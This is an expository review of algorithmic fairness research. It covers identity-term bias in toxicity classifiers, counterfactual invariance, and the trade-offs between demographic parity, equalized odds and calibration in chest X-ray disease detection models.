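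Deciding which features to remove is mostly easy for professors and nurses because the two jobs have little in common. It would be harder for physicians and surgeons, or for a feature that responds to midwifery. Such a feature is evidence that someone is a nurse, but also that the person is a woman. Removing it could make the classifier fail to identify some midwives as nurses, while keeping it could put male nurses at a disadvantage. Two people who understand the feature equally well could still disagree about whether to remove it. Measuring how either choice affects male nurses would require test biographies with gender labels.

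## Online comments that mention identity: when a group word matters to the label

People can disagree about whether midwifery in a biography is evidence of occupation or of gender, and group names in online comments raise a similar difficulty. The word "gay" usually has no bearing on whether a comment is abusive, but some commenters use it as an insult.

### Harmless comments that classifiers flag

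Much of the research on this problem uses CivilComments, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The dataset contains about 1.8 million comments. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), they come from independent English-language news sites and date from 2015 to 2017, and up to ten annotators judged most of them. A comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation.

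For 450,000 of the comments, annotators also recorded which groups the text mentions. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which uses the same data, points out that a toxic comment labeled with a group mentions that group but doesn't necessarily attack it.

Of all the comments, 8% are toxic, but the rate is 14% for comments that mention women, 21% for those that mention transgender people and 28% for those that mention homosexuality. A classifier can therefore lower its average error by treating the mention itself as evidence of toxicity.

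Liu and colleagues cite a classifier that was 92.6% accurate on average but only 69.2% accurate on harmless comments that mention Black people, such as "I am a black woman". It labelled the rest of those comments toxic. The average is also less impressive than it looks, since labelling every comment in the full collection harmless would be 92% accurate. In their own experiments, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 59.4%. Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to misclassified comments, raised this to 69.3%. Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with low accuracy, reached only 69.9%, even though it had group labels for all the training comments.

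Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective, a free toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. They measured how often a toxic comment that doesn't mention a group gets a higher score than a harmless one that does. For simple artificial sentences containing "homosexual", this happened 43% of the time in the first version, worse than chance. Jigsaw then added mostly short, harmless comments containing such words to the training data, and in a later version the figure was 91%. Results for short real comments also improved, but they changed much less when comments of all lengths were included.

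### Do moderation services still do this?

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial services with over five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows their results on CivilComments samples with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. For the last two columns, half of the test comments mentioned the group and half were sampled at random.

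| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | AUC, all comments | AUC, Black people | AUC, LGBTQIA+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

All five services had a lower AUC for both groups than overall. Perspective's good results may partly reflect familiarity with the data, since Jigsaw also produced CivilComments.

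Hartmann and colleagues also replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority in otherwise identical sentences. Changing the word to "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was small for women and Black people, and scores often fell slightly for Latino people. On another dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 comments about Jewish people, although half were harmless.

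The same services missed a lot of hate speech that avoids slurs and group names. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful examples in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of such speech. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely too heavily on group names, which would explain both kinds of error.

This is good evidence that the problem persisted well after researchers had described it, but it covers the services as they were in 2024, and newer models may do better. Jigsaw has since announced the end of Perspective, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) discusses. Open classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comment datasets could have learned the same association.

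### One comment, two causal stories

A natural remedy is to require counterfactual invariance, which means that the classifier's score f(X) stays the same when only the attribute A changes. Here A is whether the comment mentions gay people. Under this requirement, a classifier that flags "The gay mayor is an idiot" should also flag "The mayor is an idiot".

Ordinary data don't contain both versions of each comment. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what an invariant classifier's scores must look like across different comments. Their main theorem covers three ways in which the data could have arisen, two of which lead to the same condition:

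- If the label causes the text, then f(X) ⊥ A | Y.
- If the text causes the label, and A and Y share an unrecorded common cause, then f(X) ⊥ A.
- If the text causes the label, and A and Y are associated only because of how people selected the data, then f(X) ⊥ A | Y. This case also assumes that the parts of the text unaffected by A contain everything in the text that matters to the label.

A classifier satisfies demographic parity if its predictions are independent of the group attribute, f(X) ⊥ A, and equalized odds if they are independent of it given the label, f(X) ⊥ A | Y. Invariance can imply either criterion, depending on the causes behind the data.

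The comment about the mayor can illustrate both directions. A classifier that flags any comment containing an insult such as "idiot" and ignores everything else is invariant to mentions of gay people.

**The text causes the label.** An annotator reads the comment about the mayor and labels it toxic because of the word "idiot". Suppose 1,000 comments mentioning gay people come from one website and 1,000 other comments from a second, with 100 insults in each set. The first website's comments happen to go to stricter annotators, who label the 100 insults toxic, along with 100 comments that are merely blunt. The second website's annotators label only the insults toxic.

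The classifier flags 10% of each set, so it satisfies demographic parity. But it detects only half of the comments labelled toxic in the first set and all of them in the second, which violates equalized odds. Imposing equalized odds could lead the classifier to flag blunt comments only when they mention gay people, so it would no longer be invariant.

**The label causes the text.** In this case, the label is the writer's intention. For example, someone wants to attack the mayor, so they write "idiot". Suppose that 28% of writers who mention gay people are hostile, compared with 8% of other writers, and that 90% of hostile writers use an insult, compared with 5% of friendly ones.

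The same classifier now flags 288 of 1,000 comments that mention gay people (252 hostile and 36 friendly) and 118 of 1,000 other comments (72 hostile and 46 friendly). It violates demographic parity because these rates differ, but it satisfies equalized odds because it flags 90% of hostile comments and 5% of friendly ones in both sets. To satisfy demographic parity, it would have to miss more hostile comments that mention gay people or wrongly flag more friendly comments that don't.

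The way comments are selected can reverse the condition even when the text causes the label. If an archive keeps every toxic comment but discards half of the harmless ones that mention gay people, a larger share of the remaining comments that mention gay people will be toxic. The remaining harmless comments still look the same as before, so the comparison between groups has to be among comments with the same label.

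Veitch and colleagues tested this on product reviews. They changed the spelling of common words such as "the" so that it correlated with the star rating, and penalized classifiers for violating one condition or the other. In this data the label causes the text, because reviewers write to explain their rating. Reversing the spelling changed as few as 1.4% of predictions with the matching penalty, but at least 2.8% with the wrong one. Strong versions of the wrong penalty also greatly reduced accuracy. In a more natural task, predicting whether a review was of clothing, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in positive and negative adjectives.

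### Which story fits the comments?

Annotators labelled CivilComments after reading the text, which suggests that the text causes the label. But Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the direction of causation "vexed", because one can often see the label as either the annotator's reaction or what the writer had in mind.

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, combine the two. In their account, a writer's intention shapes the whole comment, including whether it names a group, and an annotator then labels the comment. This seems realistic. If hostile writers both name gay people and use insults more often than other writers, insults will be more common in comments that mention gay people. Even a classifier that reacts only to insults would then violate demographic parity, and it would satisfy equalized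 odds only if the annotators' labels captured the writers' intentions well.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their theory assumes that the parts of the text unaffected by the attribute are also statistically independent of it. If they aren't, the penalty removes more information than necessary. Satisfying the right condition still doesn't guarantee invariance, because changing the attribute could raise some of a classifier's scores and lower others without changing their overall distribution.

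### Swapping one group's name for another

With text, a developer can also create the missing versions directly. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They tried three remedies, using a list of identity words:

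- Blindness replaces every listed word with the same placeholder.
- Augmentation adds copies of training comments with the identity words swapped and the labels unchanged.
- Logit pairing penalizes the classifier for scoring a comment x and its swapped version x′ differently. It minimizes the usual loss plus λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|, where g is the score before conversion to a probability.

| Measure | Standard training | Blindness | Augmentation | Logit pairing (λ = 5) |
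|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change after a swap, listed words | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Average change after a swap, other identity words | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.076 |
| Average difference between groups in harmless comments passed | 8.4 points | 3.9 points | 6.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Average difference between groups in toxic comments detected | 8.2 points | 11.4 points | 8.3 points | 11.2 points |
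| Score for "Some people are gay" | 98% | 61% | 82% | 14% |
| Score for "Some people are straight" | 2% | 61% | 11% | 14% |

Overall performance barely changed, with an AUC of 0.962 to 0.964 for every method. But blindness achieved equal treatment partly by making the classifier more likely to rate comments mentioning straight people as toxic too, and none of the methods helped much with words missing from the list. Making the classifier invariant to group names through blindness or strong logit pairing also improved one part of equalized odds and worsened the other, because the treatment of harmless comments became more equal between groups while the detection of toxic comments became less equal.

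A likely reason is that some swaps should change the prediction. Garg, Perot and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" isn't. A swap can also make a harmless comment toxic, as when "black power" becomes "white power". Standard training caught 83 toxic comments containing identity words that strong logit pairing missed, and 27 of these had an asymmetric swap. None of the 20 that only strong logit pairing caught had one. One of the researchers judged which swaps were asymmetric, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the pattern fits a classifier that ignores the word that makes a comment abusive.

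Applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where they expected fewer asymmetric swaps, didn't avoid the problem. The average change after a swap in toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned nearly the same representation for all the identity words and used it in toxic comments too.

### Choosing which swaps to use

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) proposes to filter the swaps with a language model. It keeps a swapped sentence x′ only if the model considers it at least as likely as the original:

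P(x) ≤ P(x′)

A sentence that expresses a stereotype about one group usually becomes less likely when another group is swapped in, so the filter removes many asymmetric swaps. An earlier paper on the approach, *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020), reports more consistent treatment of the remaining swaps with little change in the detection of hate speech. But likelihood measures how typical a sentence is, not how abusive it is. The earlier paper notes that stereotypical content isn't always hateful, so the filter may discard some swaps that should leave the label unchanged.

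In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) used word lists and language models to generate pairs of comments, then asked crowdworkers whether a toxicity classifier should treat the two comments in each pair alike. The crowdworkers said it should for more than 75% of the pairs. Dorner and colleagues also trained a second classifier to predict these judgements, so that people didn't have to review every pair. They evaluated it against the majority view, because annotators can disagree about a pair.

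Even a good set of swaps can miss a bias against a whole category. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), simple swaps lowered Perspective's scores by 0.08 on average, while more varied rewrites by a language model lowered them by 0.15. Swaps between religions had especially little effect, and the paper suggests Perspective may treat all mentions of religion as similarly toxic. Such a classifier would pass a test that replaces "Muslim" with "Christian" but still treat religious people's harmless comments unfairly.

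Slurs are harder still. Replacing a slur with a neutral name can remove the abuse, but members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it for themselves without hostility, and the text may not show who is speaking. In Hartmann and colleagues' review of comments that the services had wrongly flagged, reclaimed words accounted for 10% of OpenAI's errors and 6% of Amazon's, and dialect accounted for another 7% of each service's errors. A comment in dialect may have no single word to swap, because dialect affects grammar and spelling throughout the sentence. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which features of African-American English were more strongly correlated with hate-speech labels than those of white-aligned English.

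### When the label itself is in dispute

All of this assumes that the labels are right. CivilComments records the proportion of annotators who called each comment toxic. Researchers usually convert this to a majority verdict, so a comment that four out of ten annotators called toxic counts as non-toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reread supposed errors in two other datasets. Among the comments that Perspective had flagged wrongly according to the labels, they judged 13% to be hateful and were unsure about another 11%.

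Annotators' own identities may also affect their judgements. To study this, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) collected 382,500 new judgements of 25,500 comments from CivilComments, or 15 per comment. A third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned African Americans. The published data include every judgement, so a developer can examine disagreements that a majority vote would hide.

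Bansal and Sharma tried to detect bias in the existing labels. They estimated how much adding a word changes the probability of a "toxic" label if the rest of the comment stays the same:

effect = average of P(toxic | rest of text, word present) − P(toxic | rest of text, word absent)

They train a model to predict the label with and without the word, then correct the result for the model's errors, giving more weight to combinations of word and context that are rare in the data. The estimated effect was 22.3 percentage points for "gay", 14.6 for "racist", 12.9 for "black", 9.9 for "white" and 0.1 for "guys". They suggest the figures for "gay" and "black" may indicate annotator bias. That is plausible, but some of the effect of "gay" could come from comments that use it as an insult, and an average doesn't show how much each contributes.

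Bansal and Sharma argue that a classifier should learn a word's estimated effect on the label instead of always ignoring the word. This can preserve average accuracy, but it may do little to improve accuracy for the worst-served group. In a version of CivilComments where they had strengthened the link between "kill" and toxicity, average accuracy was 79.7% for their method, 79.4% for standard training and 73.2% for group DRO. On harmless comments containing "kill", accuracy was 10.1% for their method, 5.8% for standard training and 44.9% for group DRO. If the estimated effect reflects annotators' bias, the method also teaches the classifier that bias. Bansal and Sharma allow developers to set the effect to zero for fairness, but then somebody has to decide which effects are legitimate.

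### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, would avoid that decision by treating all such correlations as spurious. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no word should predict the label on its own:

P(y | word i is present) = 0.5 for every word i, when there are two labels

Their example is the word "amazing", which predicts a favourable film review. A competent reader knows the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and wouldn't judge a review by it alone. In their view, the correlation reflects how people happen to write reviews, not what the sentences mean.

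They model these correlations as the result of selective collection. Suppose that the ideal data are balanced, but the person collecting them rejects each unfavourable review containing "amazing" with probability r. Of the remaining reviews that contain "amazing", the proportion that are favourable is then 1/(2 − r), or 67% if r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct the imbalance, and it makes small imbalances easier to detect. A word that appears with one label 52% of the time is unremarkable in 100 examples but is four standard errors from balance in 10,000.

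Eisenstein, who also worked on the paper by Veitch and colleagues, replies that a word can be informative without being a problem. In "The pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a favourable review. But changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the verdict the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" may reverse it. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" to mean bad.

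Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that neither property implies the other. If 80% of pizza reviews are favourable, "pizza" is informative even though changing it would never change the label. If exactly half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation, "delicious" and "not delicious" are equally common. "Delicious" is then uninformative, but replacing it with "disappointing" still reverses the label. Making every word uninformative would require several such exact balances at once, which he considers extremely rare in realistic language.

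He recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change it. Identifying these words requires knowledge of the task. Replacing "gay" wouldn't change the label of "The gay mayor is an idiot", but it could change the label of "That's so gay". A list of forbidden words is therefore not enough, because whether the label is invariant depends on the sentence the word appears in.

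The two positions overlap, because Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately. For moderation, Eisenstein's distinction is more useful, since a classifier that gave no weight to "idiot" would miss many insults. But Gardner and colleagues are right that even a word like "idiot" is unreliable without its context. A classifier that relied on it alone would flag "Stop calling him an idiot". Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial services wrongly flagged comments that argue against hate speech.

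## Disease prediction across sex and race: when removing group information creates new disparities

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists have generally assumed that nobody could. The image has no visible marker of race that an editor could find and replace, as they could the word "gay" in a comment. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it remained high at hospitals that had supplied no training images.

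The researchers tested possible explanations for how the networks recognised race and mostly ruled them out. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks recognised race about as well in patients with no disease, and in most cases they needed only one ninth of the image. A developer therefore could not hide race by masking one particular region.

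### Encoding race and using it

A network trained to detect disease may encode race without using it, just as a network can encode the background of a bird photograph and give it little weight. Suppose a representation is two numbers, where the diagnosis depends only on their sum and race is related to their difference. Anyone with both numbers could predict race, but changing the difference without changing the sum would not affect the diagnosis.

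Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that little can be concluded from being able to decode a group attribute from a model's representation. They froze the representations of several networks and trained a new last layer on each to predict race. The table gives the AUC for telling each group from the others on X-rays from CheXpert, a large Stanford collection.

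| What the network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, to detect disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of white patients only, to detect disease | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to diagnose patients by race. Its features still predicted race about as well as the disease detectors' features did. A network can use race only if its features predict race well, but features that do so don't show that the network uses race.

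A difference in error rates between groups isn't sufficient evidence either. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to classifiers that wrongly label patients from under-served groups as healthy. Glocker and colleagues also saw this on CheXpert, where their network labelled 23% of Black patients who had a finding as "no finding", compared with 20% of such white patients. After they resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the figure was 20% for both. A difference remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with the network detecting 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in white patients.

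Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race for either task, though they warn that their methods could miss a weak connection. Mislabelled training images are another possible cause of the remaining gap, and resampling can't correct the labels.

### From invariance to fairness criteria

Even so, a developer may prefer a representation from which nobody can infer race or sex. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, and later Parikh and colleagues, worked out what such a representation would guarantee.

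The network computes a representation Z, and its last step turns Z into a prediction Ŷ, using the same rule for everyone. Let S be the set of representations that lead to a positive prediction. Then for each group a,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Z is in S | A = a)

Under marginal invariance, Z has the same distribution in every group. The right-hand side is then the same for every a, and so is the left-hand side, which is demographic parity. The same step works among people with a given true label y:

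P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Z is in S | A = a, Y = y)

Under class-conditional invariance, the right-hand side doesn't depend on a, so the predictions satisfy equalized odds.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Equalized odds for a yes-or-no prediction requires only that two rates match across groups, whereas class-conditional invariance requires the whole distribution of the representation to match. A developer who wants equal error rates can therefore pursue them without changing the representation, for example by adjusting the decision threshold.

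### The price of parity

When one group is ill more often than the other, demographic parity forces a classifier to make mistakes, and one can calculate the minimum. Let π_a be the prevalence of the disease in group a, meaning the share of people who have it, and let e_a be the classifier's error rate there. Each mistake changes the number of people called ill by one, so the share called ill can differ from the prevalence by at most e_a. Under parity this share is the same number, q, in both groups. Therefore

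e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − π₀| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

With prevalences of 30% and 10%, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the X-rays are or however large the network. In two groups of 1,000 people, these are the best results possible for three values of q:

| Share called ill in both groups | Ill people missed where prevalence is 30% | Healthy people called ill where prevalence is 10% |
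|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 of 300 | 0 of 900 |
| 20% | 100 of 300 | 100 of 900 |
| 30% | 0 of 300 | 200 of 900 |

In the first row, all the errors are in the sicker group. The classifier finds every ill person in the healthier group but only a third of the ill people in the sicker one, whereas a perfect classifier would have found them all. A developer who imposed parity to protect the sicker group would therefore have harmed it.

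All three rows violate equalized odds, and so does any useful classifier that satisfies parity here. If both groups had the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), the difference between the shares called ill would be

(π₁ − π₀) × (TPR − FPR)

With these prevalences, that is 0.2 × (TPR − FPR). It is zero only if the classifier labels ill and healthy people as ill at the same rate, which would make its predictions worthless.

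Parity may still be a reasonable goal when predictions are used to distribute limited resources, a setting Petersen and colleagues mention. It is much harder to defend for diagnosis.

### Calibration and severity

A risk score calibrated by group must average 30% in the first group and 10% in the second, because those are the shares of people who are ill. Marginal invariance requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups, and hence the same average, so a score cannot be both calibrated by group and marginally invariant.

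Class-conditional invariance conflicts with calibration for the same reason that one shadow on the lung implied different risks at Mount Sinai and NIH. It makes each score r equally common among the ill people of both groups, and equally common among the healthy people of both, so only the prevalence makes the odds of illness differ:

odds in group a = π_a / (1 − π_a) × p(r | ill) / p(r | healthy)

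If a score is five times as common among ill people as among healthy ones, a person with that score has about a 68% chance of illness in the first group and a 36% chance in the second. The conflict disappears in special cases, such as perfect prediction, but real classifiers don't meet those conditions.

How much calibration matters depends on how people use the score. If a hospital only sorts patients into "scan again" and "send home", equal error rates may matter more. If a doctor weighs a 50% risk against the dangers of an operation, that estimate has to be accurate. Petersen and colleagues consider equal error rates a sensible aim in some cases, but see no clear ethical reason to make entire risk distributions match across groups.

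Class-conditional invariance can also erase differences among patients with the same label. Suppose 80 of 100 ill men have a severe form of a disease, but only 20 of 100 ill women do. The representation must have the same distribution for ill men and ill women. If it places 50 of each in a region for severe cases and 50 in a region for mild ones, it puts at least 30 severely ill men in the mild region and at least 30 mildly ill women in the severe region.

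The network could achieve this invariance only by treating a severely ill man differently from a severely ill woman with a similar X-ray, or by ignoring severity. **Making a representation invariant to sex can thus require the network to use information about sex.** An audit of the last layer would miss this unequal treatment because it happens earlier, while the network computes the representation.

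Other differences of this kind don't show up in the labels, such as unrecorded subtypes of a disease. The disease can also be harder to see in some groups than in others. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast or fat tissue that obscures part of an image. A good classifier should be less confident about patients with more of this tissue, and matching the groups' distributions would prevent that.

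### Seven tasks, three classifiers

Parikh and colleagues tested these arguments on five tabular datasets unrelated to disease and on CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays. The tabular tasks were to predict a high income (Adult), a high-level occupation (the Dutch census), a high rate of violent crime in a community (Communities and Crime), a missed loan payment (Taiwan credit) and reoffending within two years (COMPAS). The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The groups were women and men in every dataset except COMPAS, where they were Black and white defendants, and Communities and Crime, where they were communities with larger and smaller Black populations.

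The researchers varied the prevalences by discarding positive examples. In the setup below, they removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower proportion of them. After this, 20% of the women and 62% of the men in the Dutch training data had a high-level occupation. They compared standard training with two versions of a method that penalizes differences between the groups' distributions in the representation, one aimed at marginal invariance and the other at class-conditional invariance.

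The equalized-odds gap measures how far the error rates differ between groups, so lower is better.

| Task | Equalized-odds gap, standard | Equalized-odds gap, marginal | Equalized-odds gap, class-conditional | AUC, standard | AUC, marginal | AUC, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
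| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Edema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Marginal invariance brought the classifier closer to demographic parity, as expected from the theory. On the Dutch data, the difference between the shares of women and men with a positive prediction fell from 0.30 to 0.01. But the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the classifier became much less accurate. In every run, the sum of the two groups' error rates was at least the theoretical minimum, which for a classifier that only approximates parity is the difference in prevalence minus the remaining parity gap.

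However, marginal invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The paper's title says that removing demographic information "can" create new bias, and these results suggest that it does not always do so.

The formula for the difference between the shares called ill helps explain why the results vary. If the groups differ in prevalence, some parity gap should remain even with equal error rates. The class-conditional classifiers give a rough estimate of that gap, which is 0.27 on the Dutch data, 0.10 on COMPAS and 0.05 for edema. With standard training, the gaps were 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15. On the Dutch data, the standard classifier's gap was already close to the estimate, and marginal invariance removed a difference that should have stayed. For edema, the standard network made the difference between the sexes about 0.10 too large, while marginal invariance made it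 only about 0.04 too small.

Results with a weaker penalty fit this account, since partial removal equalized error rates better than near-complete removal. For edema, marginal removal at a middle setting left a parity gap of 0.07, compared with 0.01 under near-complete removal, but the equalized-odds gap was 0.02 instead of 0.05. For cardiomegaly, the equalized-odds gap at the middle setting was 0.01. The account doesn't explain the results on Adult, where the standard classifier also had far too large a parity gap but marginal invariance made error rates more unequal.

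Class-conditional invariance did better overall. It reduced the equalized-odds gap in six of the seven tasks and never lowered AUC by more than 0.03. The exception was Communities and Crime, which has only 400 test examples. The results on Adult call for a little caution, because a separate listing of individual runs in the same paper gives class-conditional gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, which doesn't fit the 0.08 in the main results.

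The gaps also depend on the decision threshold. Those in the table use thresholds that maximize TPR − FPR. With the common threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance increased the equalized-odds gap only on the Dutch data, from 0.06 to 0.22. On Adult it lowered the gap from 0.39 to 0.06, but this was hardly a success because the classifier now made very few positive predictions for anyone.

Calibration got worse, as predicted. For edema, the network with standard training estimated the average risk for each sex to within about one percentage point. With marginal invariance, it overestimated women's risk by 7 points on average and underestimated men's by 3. With class-conditional invariance, it overestimated women's risk by 5 points and underestimated men's by 2.

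### When prevalence changes

Prevalence can change after a hospital starts to use a classifier, for instance because doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. Suppose that a larger share of women are ill than before, but the distribution of features within each combination of sex and disease status stays the same. Class-conditional invariance still holds because it compares only people with the same label, but marginal invariance no longer does because the overall distribution for women now contains more ill patients.

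Parikh and colleagues trained classifiers on groups with equal prevalence. When they tested these classifiers on groups with very unequal prevalence, the parity gap of the marginally invariant classifier rose from 0.02 to 0.19. The equalized-odds gap of the class-conditionally invariant classifier stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03.

This robustness is no longer guaranteed if the new female patients have milder disease than the earlier ones, because ill women then look different from before. Petersen and colleagues point out more generally that invariance is a property of a network and a dataset together. A representation that is invariant on one hospital's carefully selected images may not be invariant on another hospital's ordinary patients.

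### Equal but worse

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds by improving for the worse-served group or by getting worse for the better-served one. If it detects 90% of cases in men and 80% in women, missing another 10% of the men's cases closes the gap without helping either group. Researchers call this levelling down. Parikh and colleagues describe it as a known risk of class-conditional invariance, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the same warning about their own results in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*.

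Worst-group accuracy rises only if the worst-served group does better, so levelling down does not improve it. However, it can rise while a large gap between groups remains. If a developer reports both the error rates of each group and the gap between them, readers can see whether there was levelling down or a large gap remains. Petersen and colleagues recommend this kind of detailed comparison, along with collecting more data from poorly served groups and checking whether their labels are right.

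Marginal invariance can be worse than levelling down. In the example with prevalences of 30% and 10%, it may harm only the group with 30% prevalence, which may already have been the worse served.

### How much does "removal" remove?

None of these methods made group membership undetectable. On the Dutch data, marginal invariance reduced the AUC for predicting sex from the representation from 0.77 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. For edema, the AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.62. The X-ray results are therefore evidence about the effects of greatly reducing the encoded information about sex, and exact invariance might have done more harm.

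More popular methods removed far less group information. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the group from the first network's representation, while the first is trained to prevent this. When Parikh and colleagues applied this method to edema detection, independent classifiers could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.95, even though the equalized-odds gap was only 0.03. After LEACE, which removes the group information that linear classifiers can use, nonlinear classifiers could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.96. A few methods made sex nearly undetectable, but they also made the network worse at detecting edema.

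Parikh and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the favourable results in earlier research. They think the methods helped because they failed to remove group information and only discouraged the network from encoding more of it than necessary. This is plausible, and their own results at moderate settings support it. Their explanation also implies that a small fairness gap does not prove that the representation is invariant.

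### The case for removing shortcuts

Encoded race or sex may still cause harm. The strongest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the task, training method and settings, and measured how often each network missed disease in different groups. For some tasks, the rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

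Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays with no finding, 0.71 for race in detecting pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Each figure compares networks trained for the same task on the same collection, so the correlations don't simply reflect some diseases affecting the groups more unequally than others. But they don't establish that stronger encoding causes larger gaps, since a training method could reduce both without one causing the other.

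Group DRO and adversarial training closed many of these gaps on new patients from the same hospital, with little loss in AUC, but the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on X-rays from elsewhere. In a separate test, a network trained at Stanford misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at about the same rate there, but in Boston the rate was 3.2 points higher for women than for men. The rate was higher in Boston than at Stanford for both sexes, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

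A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for making this choice with data from the original hospital. They tested the rules on 42 combinations of task, attribute and new dataset, after excluding networks with poor overall performance. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps at the new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial removal did best.

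If a network has learned that older patients are usually ill, its errors will depend on how true that is of the new hospital's patients. A network that encodes less information about age should be less affected, which is why the rule might work. The rule is also practical, because it needs group labels only where the developer trains the network. Only two of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used recorded race, so nobody could have measured a racial gap at most of the new hospitals.

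These results are compatible with those of Parikh and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction. Yang and colleagues chose the networks that encoded the attribute least, but those networks weren't necessarily invariant. The adversarial method they favour is the one that left sex almost fully decodable in Parikh and colleagues' study. They also measured differences in error rates rather than demographic parity. They found the same conflict with calibration when they looked at X-rays with no finding, where networks with smaller fairness gaps between age groups had larger differences in calibration. Both groups of researchers accept that a classifier should sometimes depend on a demographic attribute. Yang and colleagues' example is breast cancer, where sex directly affects the risk.

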